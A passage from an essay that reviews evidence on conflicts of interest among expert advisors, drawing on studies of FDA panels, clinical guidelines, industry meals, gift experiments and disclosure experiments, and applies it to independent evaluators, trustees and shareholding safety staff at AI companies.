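The intervals for all four types include 1, so each result is compatible with no effect. For guidelines, the data are compatible with conflicted panels being anywhere from 7% less likely to 69% more likely to make a favorable recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a later guide for readers, therefore treats the influence of conflicts on guidelines as uncertain. Only the combined estimate has an interval that excludes 1, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance. Still, all four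 estimates are above 1, which would be unlikely by chance alone. If the guideline estimate is right, a doctor who read nine guidelines by conflicted authors would find about one more favorable recommendation than in nine by authors without conflicts.

The reviewers also pooled 17,816 individual committee votes and got a more precise risk ratio of 1.14 (1.07–1.21). However, the review includes the work of Lurie, Ackerley and Pham-Kanter, so this result doesn't independently confirm what they found at the FDA.

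The quality of the underlying studies is a bigger problem than the width of the intervals. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged the methods of only one of the 21 studies to be adequate. Fifteen studies compared documents about different drugs or different groups of patients. Companies may spend more on experts in the fields where their drugs work best, in which case conflicted authors would write more favorable recommendations even if they were fair. However, eleven studies counted only the ties that authors disclosed in the documents, so the comparison group probably included some conflicted authors, which made the difference look smaller. The evidence was of low or very low certainty by a standard grading system.

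In *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a version of their review for Cochrane, the international network that reviews medical evidence, the same researchers advise doctors and patients to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. This advice is sensible even on weak evidence, because switching to an equally good guideline takes a reader almost no effort. Replacing panel members is harder, and the evidence in the review isn't enough to tell whether doing so is worthwhile.

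The estimate for opinion pieces is the highest of the four and the least certain. One explanation the reviewers offer is that opinion writers have more freedom to interpret the evidence, whereas guideline panels increasingly follow standard methods. If that is right, conflicts of interest may also have more influence on embedded evaluators in AI companies, who have few standard methods to follow.

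### The dispute over rosiglitazone

In 2007 a pooled analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug, to heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, gives the odds ratio as 1.43, with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The interval barely excluded 1, so experts could reasonably disagree about the danger, and they did, in hundreds of articles.

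Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010), in *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, collected 202 of these articles, by 180 lead authors. Two reviewers who couldn't see the authors' financial ties classed 31 authors as favorable to the drug, 84 as neutral and 65 as unfavorable. Favorable authors denied that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attack. The researchers then looked for ties in the articles, in the authors' other publications and online. Of the favorable authors, 87% had ties to GlaxoSmithKline, compared with 20% of the unfavorable ones.

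These percentages show how common ties were among people with a given opinion. It is more useful to compare the opinions of people with and without ties. Among the 96 authors who took a side, 27 of the 40 with ties to GlaxoSmithKline defended the drug (68%), compared with 4 of the 56 without such ties (7%). Leaving out the neutral authors probably exaggerates this gap, but it is still far wider than any in the FDA's voting records.

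This is partly because the study counted more extreme conflicts. It counted working for a drug company as a tie, whereas the FDA screens out members with large financial interests. It also counted ties that authors disclosed up to two years from their article's publication, so the data don't establish whether the money or the opinion came first, and GlaxoSmithKline had an incentive to hire people who already thought its drug was safe.

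Ties to a competitor were hard to interpret here too. Authors who defended rosiglitazone often had ties to the makers of its main rival, pioglitazone, but 82% of the authors with those ties also had ties to GlaxoSmithKline, which made rosiglitazone. The rival's influence is easier to see in who recommended switching drugs: authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers wrote 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended moving patients to it.

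Financial ties predicted authors' positions on rosiglitazone very well, but later evidence showed that they were a poor guide to which position was correct. In 2009, a large trial called RECORD found that the drug did not increase heart attacks. At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the trial's data and confirmed the result, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

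Recusal also depends on disclosure, because a panel can't recuse someone over a tie it doesn't know about. In the study, conflicted authors didn't disclose the conflict in 21 of their 90 articles, and in three of those they declared that they had none.

### The chest physicians' experiment

The American College of Chest Physicians publishes a widely used guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent and treat blood clots. For the ninth edition, which appeared in 2012, the organizers wanted to use the leading experts' knowledge without letting them control the conclusions. Neumann (2014), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, describes their rules:

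- The college rejected 13 of 150 nominees for excessive financial conflicts.
- A methodologist, an expert in research methods who had no conflicts, led each of the 14 chapters containing recommendations.
- Specialists with conflicts could prepare, summarize and interpret the evidence. They had to stay out of the final discussion and vote on any recommendation that their conflict affected.
- Intellectual conflicts, such as having run a trial that bears directly on a recommendation, counted as much as financial ones.

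The last rule was the most controversial. In principle, it catches conflicts that a rule about money would miss. Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues (2014), in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, examined 431 recommendations and found 63 where a panelist had a serious intellectual conflict but nobody had a serious financial one. But only half of the ten leading specialists accepted that intellectual conflicts could cause bias, and one called the idea "just crap". Some also pointed out that the methodologists had an intellectual commitment to the system they used for grading evidence, a commitment that Neumann and two fellow researchers admitted they shared. The objection is fair, and it suggests that a panel needs members with different commitments, because every member will have some.

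The panelists settled almost all of their 628 recommendations by consensus and put only nine controversies to a vote, at a conference in February 2011. They voted electronically and anonymously, and the organizers repeatedly told them not to vote where they had a conflict. *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy for managing conflicts* (Neumann, Akl and colleagues, 2013) checked whether they complied by surveying all the attendees and searching their publications for conflicts. Conflicted panelists were present for eight of the votes. In seven of these, between 5% and 33% of the conflicted panelists abstained. Across those seven votes, there were 8 abstentions where the rules required about 100.

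In the eighth vote, on specialized clinics for patients taking these drugs, all 14 conflicted panelists abstained. During that discussion, one attendee had called out to a speaker, "You are conflicted". Public embarrassment may have led panelists to abstain when instructions had not, but the full compliance could also be an artifact of how conflicts were counted. The researchers found no conflicts on this question in anyone's publications, so they could count only panelists who had declared a conflict themselves.

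The low compliance has possible explanations besides dishonesty. Before the conference, panelists had declared only the conflicts relevant to their own chapter, but then voted on questions from other chapters. Some may have misunderstood the rule, which was new and complicated. Anonymity protects junior panelists from pressure by senior colleagues, but it also meant nobody could stop a conflicted person from voting.

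The forbidden votes probably changed little. Neumann and colleagues calculated that they could have decided two of the eight questions if every conflicted panelist had voted with the majority, but the details they report make that unlikely. In one vote, the majority preferred older drugs such as warfarin to injected heparins by ten votes. Nine of the 15 conflicted panelists had ties only to heparin makers, so joining the majority would have meant voting against their financial interest. In the other, heparins beat a combination of aspirin and a compression device by nine votes. Of the 18 conflicted voters, five had ties only to heparin makers, four only to an aspirin maker, and nine to both sides. Assuming that those with ties to one side voted for it, removing all 18 votes would have reversed the result only if all nine with ties to both sides had voted for heparins.

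The discussions mattered more than the votes, and enforcement was loose there too, according to 12 of the 15 methodologists and specialists whom Neumann's team interviewed. One methodologist admitted to being lenient because "we kept hammering the recommendations more or less until everybody was happy".

Even so, strong recommendations, which are meant for nearly all patients, fell from 64% of the guideline's total in the eighth edition to 33% in the ninth. Some participants credited the conflict policy, but the panels also applied stricter standards for grading evidence, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If the policy contributed, it probably did so through the methodologists who led the chapters, because the limits on conflicted experts were weakly enforced. Even specialists who resented their demotion thought an unconflicted methodologist was an improvement. An embedded evaluator's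 report is also more likely to come out of drafting and discussion than a formal vote, so it matters a great deal who leads the writing.

Exclusion from one panel doesn't end an expert's influence. The college restricted the involvement of the eighth edition's first author, who had taken fees from many makers of these drugs. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, a critical review of the guidelines, reports that this author then became first author of a Canadian clot-prevention guide that Pfizer partly funded. According to the review, the guide exaggerates the benefits of heparins.

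### Letting conflicted experts discuss but not vote

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology accept some conflicted members on the committees that write their joint guidelines. Their current rules, *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), require at least 51% of each committee to have no relevant ties. A tie can be relevant when the company makes a product that the guideline covers or a competing one. Competitors matter because a rival's consultant can help the rival by criticizing someone else's drug, as the articles recommending pioglitazone illustrate.

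The chair may have a relevant tie but not a significant one. A tie is significant if the person owns at least 5% of a company or $5,000 of its stock, or gets more than 5% of their gross income from it. Company employees and directors can't join at all. The chair doesn't have to be an expert on the topic. As in the chest physicians' guideline, skill at running a fair process can matter more in a leader than specialist knowledge.

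Members must report ties from the six months before the committee's first meeting, and they may not take on new relevant ties until the guideline is published. Staff check for changes every 90 days. The six-month period is short enough that an expert who stopped consulting for a drug company seven months before the first meeting would count toward the unconflicted majority, even if the relationship had lasted for years.

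The two associations also separate discussion from voting. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016) includes a table of each member's ties and the sections on which that member did not vote. The chair had no ties. The vice chair had an ownership interest in two companies and research ties to two others, and did not vote on six sections. Because the recusals are published by section, outsiders can compare them with the declared ties, which they could not do under the chest physicians' anonymous system.

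Other bodies set similar limits. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest* lets conflicted panelists join a discussion after stating their conflict aloud, but not vote on the recommendation. A co-chair without a conflict oversees the vote. The Canadian Association of Gastroenterology's policy, CAG (2019), also calls for a balance of opinion among the experts who give input. This is useful because a recused member can still persuade the people who vote.

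The cardiology associations have sometimes gone further. The *AHA/ACC Disclosure Policy* (2019) barred anyone with relevant ties from writing guidelines on preventing heart disease, including those on blood pressure, cholesterol and obesity. The associations reasoned that these guidelines could affect a very large part of the population. This matches Thompson's principle that a conflict is more serious when it could cause more harm, which would justify similarly strict rules for people who judge the most capable AI models.

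However, organizations often break their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* examined 41 organizations that required most panelists to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most panelists disclosed ties to companies. Anyone could have found the breach in the guidelines' own disclosure statements, but apparently nobody had the job of stopping publication.

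### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

On June 9, 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get each vaccine and when. His stated aim was to restore public trust in vaccine policy. Kennedy had long complained of conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency on vaccine committees, according to KFF (2025), a health policy organization. He had described this committee as "plagued" with conflicts and claimed that 97% of its members had them.

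That August, Genevieve Kanter (who had published the FDA voting study as Pham-Kanter), Lurie and other colleagues compared this claim with the committee's records in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025). They noted that Kennedy's 97% came from a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. In their own analysis of meetings from 2000 to 2024, the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8% to 5.0%, according to AJMC's *Conflicts of interest in federal vaccine advisory committees at historic lows*. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the share had stayed below 4% since 2010.

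The kind of conflict had also changed. Members most often reported research funding, which the researchers considered less worrying than personal income, according to The Sun's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*. Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'* describes conflicts involving income from vaccine makers as "virtually eliminated".

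Kennedy's concern had some historical basis. Kanter acknowledged to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, that influential vaccine committees once had high levels of reported conflicts. The study also relied on members' own reports, which may have been incomplete. But if members failed to disclose 23% of their conflicts, the rate in the rosiglitazone dispute, the true figure for 2024 would be about 6.5% instead of 5.0%, still far below 97%.

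The case against the 17 members Kennedy dismissed was weaker still. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* (2025) reports that only one of them had declared potential conflicts, a specialist in children's infectious diseases who had run vaccine trials. She had recused herself from discussions and decisions on the vaccines related to her research, so the existing rules had already dealt with the one declared case.

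Lurie, who had also been a senior FDA official, told BioSpace (*Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*) that allegations of widespread conflicts didn't match his experience at the agency. He had an interest in defending a former employer, but he had also spent years outside the agency criticizing how it handled conflicts. Democrats on the Senate's health committee opened an investigation into the dismissals. They accused Kennedy of giving a platform to "conspiracy theorists" and the new committee of basing its recommendations on pseudoscience.

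Those senators were Kennedy's political opponents, but their complaint points to a real danger in exclusion. Recusing one member leaves the rest of a committee in place, whereas dismissing everyone lets a single official choose all the replacements. That official can then use a rule against bias to select people with a different bias. An AI company that could remove an embedded evaluator by alleging a conflict would have the same power over its critics, so someone other than the company should decide whether a conflict is serious enough to justify removal.

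### Does exclusion cost expertise?

Opponents of strict rules argue that companies hire the best experts, so excluding those experts leaves worse advisors. *Federal Advisory Committees*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, makes this argument about federal health panels. The argument depends on how scarce unconflicted experts are and how much worse a panel performs without conflicted ones.

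The scarcity of experts without conflicts varies by field. TCTMD's *Conflicts of Interest Common in ACC-AHA Practice Guidelines* reports that 56% of contributors to a set of cardiology guidelines had conflicts, with the share ranging from 13% to 87% across individual guidelines. It was 81% among chairs, co-chairs and first authors, so the most senior experts were the hardest to replace. In Denmark, 8 of the 45 guidelines had only conflicted authors. By contrast, the vaccine committee filled its seats for years with very few conflicted members, and the chest physicians lost fewer than a tenth of their nominees.

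These figures count only people who served or were nominated under the rules of the time, so they don't show how many good candidates without conflicts were never asked. Using them also assumes that everyone without a conflict is equally expert, which is clearly wrong when a question depends on experience with a new drug or device that only a few specialists have used.

The harm to the advice is harder to measure. After Congress restricted FDA waivers in 2007, members' average expertise fell, but it's unclear whether their decisions got worse. For the chest physicians' guideline, the only evidence is the participants' opinions. Three methodologists worried that the result was less rich because the policy had excluded some of the field's leaders and other specialists had become less engaged. One specialist said that colleagues "felt so cut off by the policy" that they never fully engaged.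 In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the specialist fell out, and those involved said they would not work on the guideline again. Neumann suggests judging the policy by whether the recommendations fit the evidence and patients' preferences better, but admits that it isn't clear who should judge this.

The objection is much stronger against excluding experts altogether than against barring them from the decision. A conflicted specialist can still explain a trial, point out a mistake or warn that a recommendation won't work in practice. AI companies face the same difficulty in an extreme form, because the engineers who trained a model understand it best and have the most obvious conflict. Evaluators need those engineers to explain the logs and correct factual errors. The chest physicians' experience suggests that the engineers should then leave the room while the evaluators reach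 their conclusions, and that someone should check that they have left.

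## Small gifts, nominal pay and refusing shares

Letting experts keep their ties but limiting the money is a milder measure than excluding them. The FDA can waive an interest that it considers too small to affect a member's work, and the cardiology associations don't treat a small shareholding as a significant tie. Both rules assume that a small enough sum does little harm. Studies of meals for doctors and laboratory experiments on gifts cast doubt on that assumption, although they are weaker evidence about small fees for work.

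### Meals and prescriptions

Drug company sales representatives often bring lunch to a doctor's office and talk about a drug while people eat. Since August 2013, American law has required manufacturers to disclose their payments to doctors, including meals. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), matched the first five months of these records to prescriptions for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. They studied 279,669 doctors and four classes of common drugs, focusing on the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each class. Companies had made 63,524 payments connected with those four drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments and were worth less than $20 on average.

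Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had received none. The last column below converts each odds ratio into a share of prescriptions, using the drug's overall share as the baseline.

| Drug | Share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Implied share with one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
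| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The highest odds ratio is for a drug that doctors rarely prescribed, so it amounts to only about seven more prescriptions per thousand. Still, these shifts are hard to justify medically. According to UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016), experts think the generic drugs in these classes work as well as the brand-name drugs, for which Medicare patients paid $40 to $80 a month, compared with $1 for generics.

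DeJong and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish whether the meals caused the extra prescriptions. The meal records cover August to December 2013, but the prescription records cover the whole year, so doctors wrote many of the prescriptions before the recorded meal. A representative who visited in October may have chosen a doctor who had been prescribing the drug since January.

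Drug companies aim their marketing at likely prescribers. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, includes a study in which a representative's first visit was associated with 2.39 times the odds that a general practitioner would prefer the marketed drug. The second visit was associated with a smaller increase, and the third with no clear change. The study's researchers warned that representatives may have chosen the practices most likely to adopt the drug.

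A larger review by Mitchell and colleagues (2021), *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, covers 36 studies. In 30 of them, doctors who took payments prescribed more of the company's drugs, or more expensive or branded ones. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* reports that the pattern held across many specialties and types of drug. Consistent results don't rule out bias, because representatives who seek out likely prescribers in every specialty would bias all the studies in the same direction.

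Comparing whole regions doesn't solve the problem either. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments to physicians associated with higher prescribing of 2 drug classes* (2016) describes a study of 306 American hospital regions in which each additional payment, typically $13, was associated with 94 more days of anticoagulant prescriptions. An effect of that size is believable, since it amounts to about three months of treatment for one patient. But a region with many patients who need anticoagulants would also attract more sales visits.

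Some later studies have better designs. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched similar doctors and compared marketing in one year with prescribing in the next. Doctors who had received marketing prescribed more of the insulin, and the difference grew with the number of meals. The meals came before the prescriptions in this design, but matching can't account for a representative's hunch that a doctor is open to persuasion. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* cites several studies that used methods for separating cause from selection, and concludes that they strongly suggest payments change prescribing. Meals therefore probably have some effect, though likely a smaller one than DeJong's odds ratios suggest.

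Even if meals were proven to influence doctors, that wouldn't prove gratitude was the reason. The lunch comes with a sales talk, and the doctor may have found the talk convincing.

### A gift with no sales talk

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt designed an experiment that removed both the sales talk and the hope of future business. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, report the first version, with 356 students in Munich. Some played *decision makers*, who bought one of two products on behalf of a *client*, played by another student. Decision makers received a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round and instructions to act in the client's best interest. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, which made the products easy to compare. A round had four steps:

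1. The experimenters gave one of the two producers an extra token. The producer could keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who then received two tokens.
2. Both producers learned how good their products were. Because this came after the gift, the gift carried no information about quality.
3. The decision maker chose a product. Its producer earned 16 tokens and the other producer earned nothing.
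4. Everyone moved on to a new round with different, anonymous partners. Neither the client nor the producers found out which product the decision maker had chosen.

The gift was already the decision maker's to keep, so favoring the giver brought no further reward.

In sessions without gifts, decision makers chose the product that their client preferred 92% of the time. They bought from the producer who could have given a gift in the other sessions in 34% of rounds, which is below 50% because that producer more often had the worse product. When that producer gave a gift, the share doubled to 68%. In some rounds the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it, with an average payoff six tokens lower. After a gift, decision makers still bought it almost half the time, compared with less than 10% in sessions without gifts.

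When a producer could have given a gift and didn't, decision makers bought from that producer in only 21% of rounds. A company that has always entertained its advisors may therefore lose goodwill if it stops, which is a reason for companies not to start entertaining them.

Nearly all the decision makers agreed that the producer wanted to influence them, and most admitted that the gift had worked. When they were buying for themselves, they were less loyal to the giver, and the gift had no effect if the giver's product was much worse. An AI evaluator is closer to the original set-up, because the public bears most of the harm from a lenient report.

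Malmendier and Schmidt explain the results with a simple model. The decision maker at first gives equal weight to the welfare of the client and of both producers. An unexpected gift multiplies the giver's weight by a factor *k*. Suppose the giver's product is worse for the client by Δ tokens. Buying it gives 16 tokens to a person with weight *k*, while buying the other product gives 16 tokens to a person with weight 1 and Δ more tokens to the client. The decision maker favors the giver if:

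16*k* > 16 + Δ, or *k* > 1 + Δ/16

For the worst products, Δ is 6, so *k* has to exceed 1.375. A decision maker who cares roughly 40% more for the giver than for the others will therefore betray the client. When people buy for themselves, they lose the six tokens themselves. If they value a stranger's token at a fifth of their own, *k* has to exceed 2.875, which explains why the gift stopped working.

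### Smaller gifts and open gifts

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), the published version of *You Owe Me*, adds sessions, bringing the total to 740 students. In this larger sample, the gift raised the giver's share of purchases by 29 percentage points. Malmendier and Schmidt also tested several remedies. The estimates below, from their online appendix, compare each variation with the original small gift and allow for similar behavior within a session.

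| Variation, in rounds where the producer gave a gift | Change in purchases from the giver, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The client sees the gift and the choice | −6.6 | 0.27 |
| The client sees both and can punish the decision maker | −7.7 | 0.32 |
| The gift is three times as large | −13.0 | 0.10 |
| The client gives the decision maker a share of the profits | −4.4 | 0.69 |
| The client could share the profits but doesn't | +9.8 | 0.09 |

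Disclosure to the client didn't reliably reduce the favoritism, but the test involved only 18 decision makers and could have missed a useful reduction. The most encouraging result was for the worst products, where disclosure lowered purchases from the giver by 20 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The result for larger gifts is surprising because caps on gift value are based on the assumption that larger gifts have more influence. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that decision makers came to expect the larger gift, since producers gave it 92% of the time, and that people feel less obliged by gifts they expect. They also suggest that a large gift may make the giver's motive more obvious, so people resist it.

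The evidence is too weak to conclude that small gifts are worse than large ones. Only 12 people made the decisions in the large-gift sessions, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual level. DeJong and colleagues found the opposite among doctors, who prescribed more of the promoted drug after meals costing over $20, although selection could explain that too. The safer conclusion is that a small gift can be enough to bias a decision. What counts as small also depends on income, since the two tokens were a tenth of the decision maker's wage for the round, whereas a $20 lunch is a tiny part of a doctor's income.

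The students had no professional reputation to protect and nobody could trace a bad choice to them, so the experiment may overstate how much a gift would influence an expert. It also allowed only one producer to give a gift, because two gifts might have cancelled each other out. An FDA committee member whose only ties are to the sponsor is in a similar position.

### From gifts to fees

Nominal pay is a fee for work, so an advisor who has spent a day reviewing a draft report has already given something in return. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a payment strengthens the recipient's bond with the payer only if it exceeds what the recipient expected. A fee that is agreed in advance and the same for everyone should therefore create little sense of debt.

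The experiment seems to support this, since decision makers on a fixed wage served their clients well when there were no gifts. But the experimenters paid that wage, so the result supports paying advisors a fixed fee from a neutral source. It doesn't show what happens when a company with a stake in the decision pays the fee. The meal studies don't show this either, because a lunch isn't payment for work, and the speaking and consulting fees in Mitchell's review tend to be much larger than meals. A direct test would randomly assign evaluators to receive a low fee, a market fee or nothing from the assessed company, then compare their judgments on questions with known answers. Without such a test, the case for nominal pay depends on extrapolating from other kinds of payment.

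That reasoning supports part of the case, because an advisor who doesn't need the fee can afford to lose it and so has one less motive to soften a finding. But the advisor may still feel grateful for anything the company adds to the fee, such as dinners, travel, early use of a new model or the free computing that AI companies have given some evaluators. These extras are closer than the fee to the gifts in the experiment. Banning personal extras is safer than capping them, since a cap still permits the small gifts that influenced decisions in the laboratory. Schmidt told the American Economic Association (*You owe me*, 2017) that "for certain domains, we should indeed abolish them."

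Low pay can also weaken an advisor's loyalty to the people who rely on the advice. In the experiment, clients who could have shared their profits but chose not to did worse than clients who had no such option. When clients chose not to share, decision makers bought the worst products from gift givers 29 points more often than in the original version. If professionals react the same way, a public body that pays its advisors a token fee while companies entertain them makes the companies' gifts more effective.

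A professor can attend a few meetings a year for very little money, but someone who spends months inside an AI company needs a salary. If the company pays a nominal fee, only people who are well off or have another source of income can do the work. That would exclude many younger researchers, who may have the most recent technical experience. Nominal pay can also replace one conflict of interest with another, because whoever pays the advisor's main salary may do business with the company.

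### Trustees and directors

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can more easily work for little pay because they have careers elsewhere and their job isn't full-time evaluation. In July 2026, the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Ben Bernanke appointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors and states that they "hold no equity in Anthropic".

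This rule matters because the trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's public share offering to put increasing pressure on this arrangement because outside shareholders would be counting on profits.

But a ban on shares doesn't make the trustees' pay nominal. A fee of $500,000 a year would comply with it, and might make a trustee reluctant to upset the company. Anthropic has publicized the rule on shares much more than the terms of pay. No figure for the trustees' pay is readily available, so outsiders can't judge how much a trustee would lose by leaving.

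The appointment of Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs to Anthropic's oversight trust in October shows how ties can come through another employer. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Claude. He gave up that role less than three weeks before the announcement but stayed on the faculty and on its generative AI committee. Nothing suggests that this affected anyone's judgment, but a rule about shares doesn't cover a trustee who sits on a committee at one of Anthropic's customers.

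Paul Christiano, the new member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, also serves on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's risk management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He did not mention his pay or whether he holds shares in any AI company. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and overseers could meet the same standard by publishing their financial terms.

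### Safety staff who accept shares

AI companies pay many employees, including people who work on safety, partly in shares, which are worth far more than a free lunch. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a safety decision lowers the price by 5%, and that loss can matter even if the employee feels no gratitude to the company.

People argued publicly about this after Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A critic argued that nobody in such a job should stand to lose a lot of money if their own work suggests that training or releasing a model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, since shares could distort an employee's beliefs about risk, or give someone with accurate beliefs a reason to act against the public interest. He still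 planned to accept them for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted the money partly to give away, and partly for his own security and freedom, including the freedom to leave.

Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, thought shares contributed very little to bias compared with friends, colleagues and a prestigious job, and reported never thinking about the share price when arguing internally for costly safety measures. Critics replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The evidence on this is mixed. The decision makers in Munich estimated their own accuracy almost perfectly, at 64.0% against a true figure of 63.9%, but thought others had done worse. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39% of medical residents believed drug company gifts affected their own prescribing and 84% believed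 they affected other doctors'. Those two beliefs can't both be right for the group as a whole, so an outsider can't rely much on an individual's assurance.

The point about friends and colleagues is stronger, and it applies to embedded evaluators too. But it is a reason to deal with social pressure as well, and doesn't make the shares harmless. Giving the money away helps less than one might expect, as the employee with the pledge accepted, because someone who wants a charity to receive as much as possible still wants the share price to rise.

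The public can't easily tell whether a warning helps or hurts the company, and some people already suspect that talk of catastrophe is a form of marketing. An advisor without shares avoids that suspicion. Shares may still make a warning more persuasive to colleagues, as some participants thought, because the advisor would lose money along with them.

The hardest objection to a ban is that it could hurt recruitment. Shares make up a large part of total pay, so safety staff who refused them would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Good researchers who care about both safety and money might then work on capabilities instead. Carlsmith raised the option of paying safety staff the same total in cash, which would remove their stake in the share price without cutting their pay. But he noted that an employee might still keep quiet to protect a large salary.

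## Experiments on disclosing a conflict

An advisor who keeps shares or accepts a fee can still disclose the conflict. Disclosure is popular partly because nobody has to give anything up. It only protects the people who use the advice if they can correct for the bias and the disclosure doesn't make the advice worse. In experiments, both conditions often fail. But disclosure can also help by discouraging advisors from accepting financial ties at all.

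### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported the best-known of these experiments, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes it in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In each round, an *advisor* helped an *estimator* guess how much money a jar of coins contained. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisor examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made a guess. Partners were anonymous, and the experimenter shuffled them every round.

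Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. The experimenters paid the advisors in one of three ways:

- Some advisors earned more when the guess was accurate, and the estimators knew this.
- Others earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimators did not know.
- The rest had the same incentive to push the guess up, but a line in large bold type below the suggestion disclosed it.

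| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for a high guess, undisclosed | Paid for a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

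Advisors with a conflict inflated their suggestions above their private estimates by $3.32 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict and by $7.10 when the estimator did.

Estimators took more off the advice when they had a warning, but not enough. The average discount is the suggestion minus the guess:

Undisclosed: 20.16 − 16.81 = 3.35

Disclosed: 24.16 − 18.14 = 6.02

The discount grew by $2.67 while the suggestions rose by $4.00, so the average guess went up by $1.33. That increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). There is stronger evidence that estimators' errors grew (p < 0.01), and the drop in their earnings was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

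The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was luck, because the students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice pushed them toward the truth. Individual guesses were nonetheless further off than without disclosure, probably because some estimators followed the inflated advice and others largely ignored it.

### Why people discounted too little

Part of the explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the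 answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

People may also misunderstand the bias they are correcting for. According to Cain, most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, but much of the resulting bias is unintentional. Someone who trusts an advisor's honesty may therefore see no reason to discount the advice. For example, many patients accept that conflicts can affect doctors in general, but few can imagine a conflict affecting their own doctor.

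Even someone who understood all this would struggle to choose the right correction, because advisors differ. With disclosure, the standard deviation of the advisors' exaggeration was $6.35, almost as large as the $7.10 average. Subtracting $7 from every suggestion would correct too little for the worst exaggerators and too much for the honest advisors. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied overcorrection, in which people disregard good advice because the advisor has disclosed a conflict.

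### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

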